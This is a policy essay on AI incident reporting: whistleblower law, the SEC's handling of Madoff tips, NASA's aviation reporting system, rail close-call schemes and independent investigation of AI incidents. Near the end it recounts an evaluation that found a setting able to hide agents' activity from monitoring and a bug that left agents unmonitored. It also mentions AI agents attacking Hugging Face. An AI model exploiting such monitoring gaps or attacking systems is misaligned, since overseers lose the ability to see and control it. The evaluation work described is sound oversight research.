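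In an article about an earlier draft, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), they reported that an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, a typical difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. The published paper's figures may differ because the draft used a smaller set of companies.

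These results don't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because nobody randomly assigned companies to have busy or quiet hotlines. In the draft, companies with active hotlines were also more profitable, and those with weak corporate governance were less likely to have one. A well-run company might encourage its staff to report and also break fewer laws, in which case it would face few lawsuits even without a hotline. Stubben and Welch adjusted for related differences between companies, but only for those they could measure, and honest management is hard to measure.

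Cause and effect could also run the other way. Stubben and Welch note that managers may see a hotline as a liability because opponents in court can demand its records. A company that expects to be sued might therefore discourage its staff from using the hotline, and would then have few reports and many lawsuits.

The result also links lawsuits to the number of reports, not to anonymity. The hotlines let people withhold their names, but the result can't show whether companies would have done worse if they had required them. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a high number of reports as a bad sign. If a regulator or a newspaper treated it that way, AI companies would have an incentive to discourage reports and keep their figures private.

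### Whom the law protects

Anonymity sometimes fails, and some people prefer to report under their own names, so legal protection against retaliation matters as well. But anonymity can make that protection harder to use. To win a retaliation case, an employee usually has to connect the dismissal to the report, and an employer who never received a name can claim not to have known who sent it. Beri and Baker mention that some whistleblowers may go public because retaliation against a known whistleblower is easier to see.

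Even then, it can be hard to prove that someone was dismissed for raising concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns had nothing to do with it.

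The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who reported anonymously and were later identified. Once a whistleblower shows that they reported and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. The anti-corruption centre U4 notes that the directive also requires organisations with 50 or more staff to set up internal reporting channels.

| Law | Status | Whom it protects | What they may report | Who falls outside |
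|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, shareholders and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Users and outside researchers with no working connection to the company |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the law's rules on frontier AI; specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Independent contractors; employees in other jobs |
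| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a bill in November 2026 | Would protect current and former employees and independent contractors | Security weaknesses; breaches of federal law on AI; failure to respond properly to a specific danger | Everyone for now; users and outside researchers even if it passes |

A contractor who tests models for a developer could therefore be protected in the EU but not under SB 53, even if she did the same work as the developer's employees.

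Other whistleblower laws may help employees who report law-breaking, but some of the dangers that worry AI researchers break no law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and put nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The law offered him little help, though OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

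The federal bill would cover some of these cases, because a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to public safety would count even if it broke no other law. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a summary on a bill-tracking website, lists Congress, the Justice Department and the person's own employer as possible recipients of a report. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double the pay they had lost.

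Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to speed the bill through by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would give people six years to file a claim but would not pay them for reporting, although Beri and Baker recommend rewards.

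## Does a central channel lead people to defer instead of checking?

A signed, detailed report can still go unchecked if everyone who sees it believes somebody else has checked it or soon will. Suppose a government opens one national portal for AI reports, and a pharmacist uses it to report the chatbot that called warfarin and ibuprofen safe to take together. People could then defer at several points.

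The pharmacist may stop watching for similar answers, and a colleague who sees one may not report it because someone already has. The portal's staff may ask the app company what happened and accept its reply. A medicines regulator that hears about the chatbot a month later may take the portal's closed case as a finding that the chatbot is safe.

A central channel could encourage some kinds of deference and have no effect on others, so the evidence on reporters, intake staff and other authorities needs to be considered separately. The most detailed evidence on staff who accept the word of the accused comes from finance.

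### Six complaints about Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known stockbroking firm in New York and a secretive business that invested other people's money. In December 2008 he confessed that the investment business was a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays investors with other investors' money instead of profits. The SEC, which polices US investment firms, had been receiving warnings since 1992. Its inspector general, David Kotz, searched about 3.7 million e-mails and questioned 122 people to find out how the staff had handled those warnings.

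Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, counted six substantive complaints. One arrived in three versions and another in two.

| When | Source | What the SEC learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | A complaint about an associate of Madoff | An unregistered company was offering "100%" safe investments, and all the money went through Madoff |
| May 2000, March 2001, October 2005 | Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst | Madoff's returns were impossible; the last version called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" |
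| May 2003 | A respected hedge fund manager | Nobody else could reproduce Madoff's results, which had shown no correlation with the stock market in over ten years |
| April 2004 | Internal e-mails that SEC examiners found at another firm | Madoff could not be trading options as he claimed |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor who had withdrawn over $5 million | Madoff's firm was secretive and might be running a massive scheme |
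| December 2006, again in March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff had mixed a client's money with his own firm's; the second letter added that he kept two sets of records |

Markopolos worked at an investment company in Boston when he began. He took his first two versions to the SEC's Boston office. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) identifies the senior official he met there as Grant Ward. The 2005 version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs and went to Meaghan Cheung, an enforcement official in New York.

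Some of these signs were easy to test. Madoff said that he traded large volumes of options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price, and every option needs someone on the other side. According to the e-mails from 2004, the public exchanges did not have enough trading to account for his volume, and it was inconceivable that he had found anyone to trade so much privately. An investigator could settle the question by looking for the other side of the trades.

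### The check that nobody finished

The SEC examined or investigated Madoff's investment business five times without confirming his trades with an independent third party. Kotz's outside experts considered such confirmation the most critical step in investigating any suspected Ponzi scheme. More than once, staff nearly took that step.

| Inquiry | The outside check that staff began | How it ended |
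|---|---|---|
| 1992 | They wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which could show whether Madoff had traded | They got the records from Madoff |
| First of two examinations in 2004–2005 | They drafted a letter asking the brokers' own regulatory body, the NASD, for trading data | They never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review |
| Second of the two examinations | An assistant director asked the institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | It reported no activity; the assistant director did not follow up, and the examiners say they never saw the reply |
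| Investigation from 2006 | They asked the NASD whether Madoff held options on a certain date, and drafted a letter to supposed trading partners in Europe | The NASD said he held none, and staff took no further steps; they never sent the letter |

The 1992 attempt is the easiest to mistake for independent checking because the records originated with an outside company. But Madoff handed them over himself and could have altered them first. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it asked a developer for chat logs and treated them as outside evidence.

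Without outside data, staff relied on Madoff's answers. Both teams of examiners, in 2004 and 2005, caught him in contradictions, but they either disregarded these or asked him to explain and accepted even implausible explanations. The enforcement staff who took up Markopolos's complaint also caught Madoff in lies and still accepted what he told them. They were sceptical of the complaint almost from the start and turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Senator Richard Shelby said that staff had deferred more to Madoff than to the people who spotted his fraud.

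Madoff had sat on SEC advisory committees and knew some of its officials socially, so Kotz's office considered whether his standing had protected him. It found no evidence that senior officials had interfered, or that an improper connection had influenced anyone's work on the cases. Inexperience explains a good deal of why the staff failed to catch him. The enforcement staff were confused about basic aspects of Madoff's business, which left them poorly placed to reject his account of it. Markopolos (2009), in *Written Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, also ruled out corruption and blamed "systemic and structural incompetence".

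All of this is easier to see in hindsight. Cheung's lawyers argued in Morvillo Abramowitz's *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung* that Madoff had deceived sophisticated investors as well as the SEC for years. That is true, but Kotz found that numerous private firms had looked at the same warning signs and decided against investing, even though they had no power to demand documents. Their decision was easier because a fund manager can decline to invest on a suspicion. The SEC needs evidence before it accuses anyone, but a suspicion was enough to justify sending the letter to the NASD.

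### Was a central channel to blame?

The SEC had no central channel when it examined Madoff twice, in 2004 and 2005. Ponzitracker's *SEC Unveils System Designed to Catch the Next Madoff* describes tips arriving by telephone, e-mail, fax and handwritten letter at eleven regional offices and in Washington. Each office filed its tips where the others couldn't see them. The two examinations were nearly identical, and neither team knew about the other until Madoff mentioned that he had already given the same information to their colleagues.

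So staff can defer to the accused just as readily when reports arrive in a dozen places. They deferred because they lacked knowledge, time and outside data, and merging the channels would not have provided any of these.

There is also little sign that the SEC's offices deferred to each other, and a little more deference might have helped. Shelby, summarising Kotz's report, complained that employees gave so little weight to their colleagues' recommendations that one group would hastily dismiss a tip that another had found credible.

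Investors did treat the SEC's closed cases as findings. Some who had doubts about Madoff were reassured to learn that the SEC had examined him and found no fraud, and Madoff brought up the examinations when a potential client hesitated. But the examiners in 2004 and 2005 had looked mainly for front-running, which means trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from them, and had made no significant attempt to find out whether Madoff's trades existed. Some investors who relied on the examinations lost money that they might have kept if the SEC had never examined him.

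An AI developer could use a closed case in the same way. It might truthfully tell a hospital that the national AI office had received complaints about the developer's chatbot and taken no action. The hospital could not tell whether the office had tested the model, judged the complaints out of scope or run out of time.

In the Madoff case, SEC enforcement staff gave less attention to evidence that arrived after they had all but made up their minds. A later review by the agency's Office of Inspector General found that they did not adequately evaluate information they received while the case was waiting to be closed. Another authority could draw the same wrong conclusion as the investors, but the case doesn't show that happening.

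### What the SEC did with its tips afterwards

Most of the SEC's reforms to intake centralised it further. Khuzami and Walsh (2009), in *Testimony Concerning the SEC's Failure*, told senators that the agency was planning a single structure to gather, analyse, assign and monitor tips. In January 2010 the SEC created an Office of Market Intelligence to analyse the hundreds of thousands of tips and complaints it received each year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC names 6 to head new investigative units*. Compliance Week points out that tips had also been reaching individual employees by telephone, so the new office had to collect more than the tips sent to one mailbox. A shared database followed in March 2011, which let staff in one region check whether another region had received tips about the same firm.

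The database makes it less likely that two teams will examine the same firm without knowing about each other, as happened with Madoff. It also lets analysts compare complaints. In October 2005 the SEC had a hedge fund manager's doubts about Madoff, another firm's e-mails, Markopolos's list of 30 warning signs and an anonymous investor's letter, all from a span of about two and a half years. Someone who read them together would have had a harder time dismissing any one of them.

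A database doesn't make anyone check, however. Kotz's office dealt with checking in separate recommendations, of which there were 58 in all, according to the International Business Times' *Madoff scandal prompts dozens of SEC reforms*. His testimony lists drafts of many of them:

- someone experienced in the subject should review a tip before staff decide to take no further action;
- staff should interview the source in depth if a complaint looks credible and compelling;
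- the system should record why staff did or didn't act on a complaint, and who decided;
- examiners should verify a sample of trades or balances with third parties whenever a case involves specific allegations of fraud.

Only the last of these would have forced someone to post the letter. The others make it harder to close a good complaint at intake, but most of the damage in the Madoff case came after staff had opened an inquiry.

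Markopolos, who had harshly criticized the SEC, told Reuters in 2011 that the agency was now doing everything it should have done in the Madoff case. His opinion carries some weight because he had good reason to stay angry, but he was judging the reforms only a few months after the database opened.

### Why adding safeguards can make things worse

Adding more people to check in case one office defers can backfire, as the political scientist Scott Sagan described in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that this could make the facilities less secure for three reasons, which Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

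A common-mode error is one fault that defeats several safeguards together. Guards are meant to back each other up, but one who secretly works for the attackers may be able to let them past all the rest. If one guard in 1,000 would do this (an invented figure), a site with 100 guards has about a 9.5% chance of employing at least one traitor, and a site with 200 has about an 18% chance. The SEC's five inquiries into Madoff also shared a fault, since investigators never checked his claims against someone else's records.

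Social shirking means that people do less when they share a job, as when two offices with the same report each leave it to the other. Overcompensation means taking more risk because the safeguards seem strong, as some investors did when they put money into Madoff's fund because the SEC had examined him. An AI developer might shorten its pre-release tests because it expects a national reporting channel to catch whatever it misses.

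Ghaffarzadegan tested the argument by simulating a simple security system and adding guards to it. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation depends on its assumptions, so it can show that the reasoning is sound but not how much real guards shirk. Whether an extra reader does harm depends on how large these effects are.

### A second reader who copies the first

In the earlier example, two readers each miss 30% of serious reports, and either can escalate a report alone. If they judge independently, the channel misses only 9%. It misses more if the second reader can see what the first decided and sometimes simply agrees.

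Call the probability that she copies *d*. The channel misses a serious report if the first reader closes it, which happens 30% of the time, and the second reader then closes it too. She does that if she copies him, or if she reads for herself (probability 1 − *d*) and makes her own mistake (30%):

joint miss rate = 0.3 × (*d* + 0.3 × (1 − *d*))

The table applies this to the same invented channel, which receives 20 serious reports and 980 baseless ones a month. As before, each reader working independently wrongly escalates 10% of the baseless reports.

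| How often the second reader copies | Serious reports missed | Missed, out of 20 | Extra serious reports caught by the second reader | False alarms, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (*d* = 0) | 9% | 1.8 | 4.2 | 186 |
| Half the time (*d* = 0.5) | 19.5% | 3.9 | 2.1 | 142 |
| Four times in five (*d* = 0.8) | 25.8% | 5.2 | 0.8 | 116 |
| Always (*d* = 1) | 30% | 6 | 0 | 98 |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't measure any real channel. At *d* = 0.8, the second reader goes through the 888 reports the first one closed and catches less than one serious report a month. Her manager may not notice, because each file has two signatures, just as it would if she had read every report carefully. A manager who assumed the readers were independent would think the channel missed 9% of serious reports, when it missed almost three times as many.

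By the same arithmetic, if the second reader copies the first four times in five, adding him does net harm, as Sagan warned, once the first reader's miss rate rises from 30% to above about 35%. Suppose the first reader relaxes because he knows that someone will look again, and now misses 40% of serious reports. The channel then misses 0.4 × 0.86, or 34.4%, compared with 30% for one careful reader working alone.

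If the second reader never copies, shirking by the first still reduces the benefit of having two readers, but it can't make the pair worse than one careful reader. Even if he closed everything, she would still catch 70% of whatever he closed.

### Two nurses and one syringe

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer herself from the prescription. Researchers call the check "primed" if she hears the answer before she looks, as when the first nurse holds up the syringe and says, "That's five milligrams, isn't it?"

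For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses at an Australian children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did a second check when the rules required one, but it was almost never independent. These compulsory double-checks had no clear effect on errors compared with a check by one nurse. But errors were less common when nurses double-checked a dose that the rules allowed them to check alone. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a second opinion has a doubt and wants an answer. The nurses chose which of these doses to double-check, so the doses may also have differed in other ways.

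Other studies of double-checking give mixed results. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than single-checking. Of the three good-quality studies in that review, one found a significant association, one found none, and one reported only how often nurses did the check, which ranged from about half of doses to almost all, depending on the setting.

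One older study did find a difference. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites its rates as 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with a double-check and 2.98 with a single check. That is 29% fewer errors, but nurses had to double-check nearly 1,200 medicines to prevent one error, and the researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

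Some later writers overstate these results. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a 2025 review, cites Koyama and colleagues as having shown that double-checking is not effective, which is a stronger claim than "insufficient evidence". *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* notes that most of the comparisons in the Koyama review did not define independent double-checking or examine whether nurses did it. The studies therefore provide some evidence about double-checking as busy wards practise it, but very little about what two independent checks would achieve.

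In practice, people can fall far short of the procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff had to find planted errors and avoid hazards, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. They checked the dose most often, but fewer than half did even that.

Zhao and colleagues give several reasons why checks are weaker in practice than the rules suggest. Nurses are interrupted, can't find a second nurse, or decide that the risk is low. A junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. Each nurse may also pay less attention, thinking the other is responsible.

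A report about an AI system is harder to check than a syringe. The second nurse can compare the label with the prescription, and if they differ, one of them is wrong. An intake reader judging whether a chatbot conversation was dangerous has no such reference, so a colleague's verdict may be the strongest evidence in the file. That probably makes copying it more tempting. However, an intake office can more easily keep the two checks independent, because it can withhold the first verdict from the second reader, while two nurses at a bedside can hardly avoid talking.

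### Do reporters stop looking?

The nursing studies are also the closest thing to evidence on whether the pharmacist's colleagues might keep quiet because someone else has already reported the problem. Two nurses who share a duty can each leave it to the other, but the colleagues have no duty to report the chatbot and may not know that the pharmacist did.

The people who complained about Madoff did not stop looking. Markopolos pursued the case for eight and a half years, and the "concerned citizen" wrote again after fifteen months. But unusually stubborn people are the most likely to appear in an inspector general's report, so we can infer little about everyone else from these examples. Someone who saw the same warning signs and assumed that the SEC must know would have left no complaint for Kotz to find.

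This makes it hard to say whether a central channel would lead fewer people to report. A well-known portal could make people less likely to report because they are more confident that the authorities already have the facts. It could also bring in people who would never have found the right office. Counting reports wouldn't separate the two effects, since a channel might gain a hundred new reporters and lose forty who thought their reports unnecessary.

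### When deferring makes sense

An official doesn't have time to check all of her colleagues' work. If a central team knows much more about AI than she does, deferring to it may be the right choice.

Suppose a team of specialists misses 10% of serious reports and wrongly escalates 3% of baseless ones, while an official at a local office misses 30% and wrongly escalates 10%. If she replaces the specialists' verdicts with her own, she will miss three times as many serious reports as they would. She could instead reread only the reports they closed. In a month with 20 serious reports and 980 baseless ones, the specialists close two serious reports, and she would catch 1.4 of them on average if her mistakes are independent of theirs. But she would also escalate about 95 baseless reports, or 68 for each serious one she catches, so for most kinds of report her time would be better spent elsewhere.

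The argument depends on the specialists having examined the evidence. Madoff's investors took the SEC's examiners for specialists, and the examiners had the legal power to demand documents, but the teams were relatively inexperienced and had looked for the wrong offence. Deferring to specialists is reasonable when people know what the specialists examined and have some record of how often they were right. AI offices are too new to have such a record.

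A central team can also see patterns across many reports, as the FAA does with bird strikes. A local official with one report of a chatbot's error in drug advice may reasonably think it was a fluke. If the central team tells her that the same model has made the same error in nine other cities, she should change her mind, because using the team's information makes her judgement more accurate, even though it is less independent.

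### Fire alarms and police patrols

The best-known argument for relying on complaints comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz. The paper describes two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. Congress can inspect a sample of an agency's work for violations, which the paper calls "police patrols". Or it can give citizens and interest groups the means to find out what an agency is doing and object to it, then respond when they complain, which the paper calls "fire alarms".

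Critics had accused Congress of neglecting its duty because it did little patrolling. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that alarms often work better. A patrol spends much of its time on agencies that have done nothing wrong, and it can easily miss a violation outside its sample. The people an agency harms already know about the harm, and they do much of the work of finding the problem.

The same reasoning applies to a small AI office. Ten testers can't try every health app on the market, but if the office receives forty complaints about one app, they can start there. If the office spread its testers evenly instead, they might never reach that app. A central channel can therefore lead to more checking where faults are likely.

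A central channel leads to checking only if inspectors follow up an alarm with an inspection of their own. People raised the alarm about Madoff at least six times, and the SEC responded with five inquiries that relied heavily on asking him whether anything was wrong. McCubbins and Schwartz explain why an authority should use complaints to decide where to look, but their argument gives it no reason to accept the reply of whoever the complaint is about.

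Reporting channels also miss faults that users don't notice. The man with the warfarin question learned that the chatbot was wrong only because his pharmacist told him. Someone who already had ibuprofen at home might take it, suffer a bleed and never connect the bleed with the chatbot's answer. If a government treats its new portal as a reason to cut routine testing, it will lose its main way of finding such faults and will mistake the small number of complaints about them for a good sign.

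## Which arrangements keep the checking independent?

SEC staff drafted a letter that could have exposed Bernard Madoff, but their procedures did not require them to send it. Other fields have tried to make independent checks depend less on the diligence of the person handling the case. Some keep reports away from the regulator, have a separate body investigate, or let people escalate a concern when the first reader dismisses it. Auditors can also test whether a channel identifies the serious reports it receives.

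### A receiver that can't punish anyone

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had been discussing how low their clearance allowed them to go. United Airlines then revealed that similar wording had confused some of its own crews and that it had told the FAA. The FAA hadn't known what to do with the information, according to Linda Connell, who later ran the reporting system that grew out of the crash and is quoted in *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

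The FAA opened its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive them. A pilot who reported a mistake to the FAA would have been admitting it to the agency that could fine them or suspend their licence. In April 1976 the space agency NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, took over receiving the reports. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to a NASA memorandum by Billings. The FAA's deputy administrator had also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported, so the change of recipient may not fully explain the increase.

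Reports to NASA's ASRS are confidential while staff have questions, and are then made anonymous. According to the *ASRS Program Briefing*, with figures up to December 2023, two analysts screen a report within five working days. The staff, who include experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail. They then return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, remove all other identifying details and destroy the original.

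Reporters who broke a rule get limited protection. The FAA may still find that they committed a violation, but it won't fine them or suspend their licences if they meet four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found them in violation in any enforcement case in the previous five years;
- they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

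According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, NASA forwards reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to accident investigators. Pilots therefore can't use ASRS to escape punishment for crimes or accidents.

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, and AOPA put the ASRS staff at 28, some of them part-time. At NHTSA in 2014, one employee was reading 330 complaints a day. About 42% of the ASRS reports did not involve broken rules, so many people report without needing the immunity.

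ASRS is better evidence for independent intake than for independent checking. NASA has no authority to correct hazards, so when ASRS analysts find one, they alert an organisation that can, and that organisation evaluates the problem. In 2023, for example, they passed on a concern about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport's representative replied that the area met the standards, but promised to enlarge the painted "X" and move it. The system worked well there because the airport was willing to act. If a similar AI office forwarded the warfarin report to the developer and the developer called it an isolated error, the office could not make the developer act.

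Destroying the originals also prevents anyone from rechecking the analysts' work. NASA records a broad category for every report, but fewer than 20% go into the detailed database, according to the FAA. AOPA puts the share in the online version at about 7%. An auditor checking whether analysts had overlooked something serious in the rest would have to read the originals before NASA destroyed them.

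### Why the railway version stayed small

NASA also receives the reports made to the US railways' Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). *Federal Railroad Administration* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that only 23 of nearly 800 railroads took part in August 2022. Railroads outside the scheme employed about 77% of the eligible workforce, according to HSToday, so about 23% of eligible workers could use it.

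Some of the railroads that stayed out told GAO they had similar systems of their own. Rail unions say workers are reluctant to use company hotlines because they fear retribution (Fortune, 2024). If the unions are right, a company hotline is a poor substitute even when its questions are the same.

In March 2023, a month after a derailed train released toxic chemicals in Ohio, all the largest freight railroads promised to join the scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Two and a half years after the derailment, CBS News found that none had fully joined. Norfolk Southern and BNSF had started partial trials, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* still listed Norfolk Southern's trial as a pilot in March 2026. The railroads complained that the scheme was cumbersome and no better than their own procedures. CBS News also cites studies in which the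 scheme reduced accidents by about 20%, but railroads volunteer to take part, and those that do may already care more about safety.

An employer can keep a worker from being protected under C3RS, but not under the FAA's scheme. The FAA's immunity is a general rule, so a pilot can use it whether or not her airline approves. NASA explains that in C3RS, the railroad, the unions and the Federal Railroad Administration negotiate the protection for each site. A worker whose employer hasn't signed an agreement has no protection under C3RS.

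Even railroads willing to join argued about the terms. Their trade group wanted the right to discipline workers who reported the same violation more than once in five years, and said that a similar aviation hotline allowed this. If it meant ASRS, the comparison is inexact, because a pilot loses immunity when the FAA has found an earlier violation, not when she has reported one. Under the railroads' version, a worker who had already reported a violation would have good reason to hide a repeat.

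Wei and Heim say it is unclear whether aviation is the right model for AI, and most of their reasons suggest that AI is closer to rail. AI developers compete in ways that may discourage them from sharing information, and they have been reluctant to disclose details of their models and training data. A general-purpose model can cause harm in medicine, banking and schools, so a scheme would need cooperation from many more kinds of organisation. Labour unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. NASA argues in *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* that a voluntary system can't succeed without the cooperation and guidance of the people who will use it.

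AI also resembles rail more closely in the kind of punishment people fear. The FAA controls pilots' licences, so it could offer them valuable protection. An AI engineer has no licence to lose and mainly fears dismissal, which a regulator can't prevent by promising not to fine her. In rail, C3RS tried to solve this by asking employers to give up their right to discipline, but most refused to take part. A legislature could instead require employers to protect people who report from discipline, as whistleblower laws do for some AI employees.

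None of the official AI channels described earlier appears to combine a neutral receiver with immunity. California's emergency agency is perhaps the closest to a neutral receiver, but it may pass reports on to other state agencies. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database can't punish anyone, but Wei and Heim say these databases lack support from industry and government and often lack the information needed to learn from an incident.

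### An investigator who doesn't regulate

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but has no regulatory authority. Wei and Heim write that it is insulated from the political process and lets outside experts and other parties take part. Companies have a reason to cooperate because taking part gives them access to information about the incident.

Separating the two jobs also helps when the regulator may have contributed to the accident. If an AI regulator closed a complaint about a model a month before the model caused a disaster, its own investigators would have to decide whether their colleagues had made a mistake. Services Australia was in a similar position when it helped review the handling of OpenAI's e-mail.

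The NTSB's approach has weaknesses too. An investigator without regulatory power can't order anyone to fix the problems it finds. Companies that take part in an investigation may know far more about the technology than the investigators do, and could steer them towards an explanation that suits the company. This risk would be greater in AI, where most experts have worked for a large developer or hoped to.

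*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends that reporting laws cover what models do during training, evaluation and internal use. Such a law could have applied to both the Medicare intrusion and the attack on Hugging Face.

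GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. But the notice didn't automatically lead to an outside inquiry, because EU rules don't require one. The rules also don't require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

Several of GovAI's other proposals would make an investigation more useful. Governments would specify which data developers must preserve, so that investigators who arrive weeks later still have logs to examine. More reliable ways to trace an AI agent to its operator would help victims like Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents had attacked it. Developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, someone would check whether they had fixed it, and other companies would learn the lessons. GovAI also suggests trying safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences, to encourage early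 and candid reports.

The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack shows why access matters. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits on the investigation. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

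The investigators still produced a public account that OpenAI had not written, and they disclosed these limits. But the investigation took place because OpenAI had agreed to it. A law requiring independent investigations would have to specify who chooses the investigator, whether the company must provide the model and its logs, and who reads the findings. Charnock and colleagues propose terms for regular assessments that could also work after an incident. Evaluators would get the same access as the company's own risk assessors and control the text of their reports. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings it disliked, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions.

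### A second route when the first fails

An embedded assessment places outside evaluators inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. METR carried out the first at Anthropic in March 2026, when one person spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. METR found that changing one setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitoring. It also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours.

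METR's public report describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused to fix the problems. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking concerns to progressively higher levels.

| Who hears the concern | Which concerns | How this could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A senior employee responsible for safety | All findings | The employee plays down awkward findings or can't persuade the company's leaders |
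| The board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Serious or unresolved ones | Nobody has defined "serious" clearly, or the body lacks independence or power |
| A government body | Particularly serious ones that the company's own bodies have failed to address | The developer refuses to host evaluators who could report it |

Their example of the senior employee is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves releases, so evaluators could face the same conflict as Anthropic's staff. An agreement with evaluators could include the company's rule for staff, under which complaints about the officer go to a board member.

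Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers adopt the two internal levels of escalation now and add escalation to government as the practice matures, though they expect this to be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators, but could presumably withdraw if the terms became uncomfortable. As long as companies can withdraw, evaluators are least likely to have a way to escalate outside the company where they most need one.

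Other industries avoid this problem by making inspection compulsory. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and federal bank examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. These inspectors work for the government, so they don't need the company's permission to report what they find to it.

Until AI has something similar, public reports can partly substitute for it. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed findings at least quarterly and list recommendations that the developer hasn't carried out. They also want evaluators to have whistleblower protection against retaliation by the developer and by their own employer. An evaluation organisation that wants the developer to invite it back may object if an employee embarrasses that developer.

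Rotation could stop evaluators from growing too close to the developer, as it can for intake staff. A waiting period before they can take a job with the developer would also help. Where there are too few experts to rotate, colleagues who don't work at the developer could review the findings.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. But Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves around outsiders or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

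A company can also create a second route internally by having auditors report directly to the board. This is standard at publicly listed firms and in finance, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to company information, and their audits can cover how concerns reach decision-makers. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor could review the file on a safety concern that Compliance had closed and ask whether anyone had tested the model.

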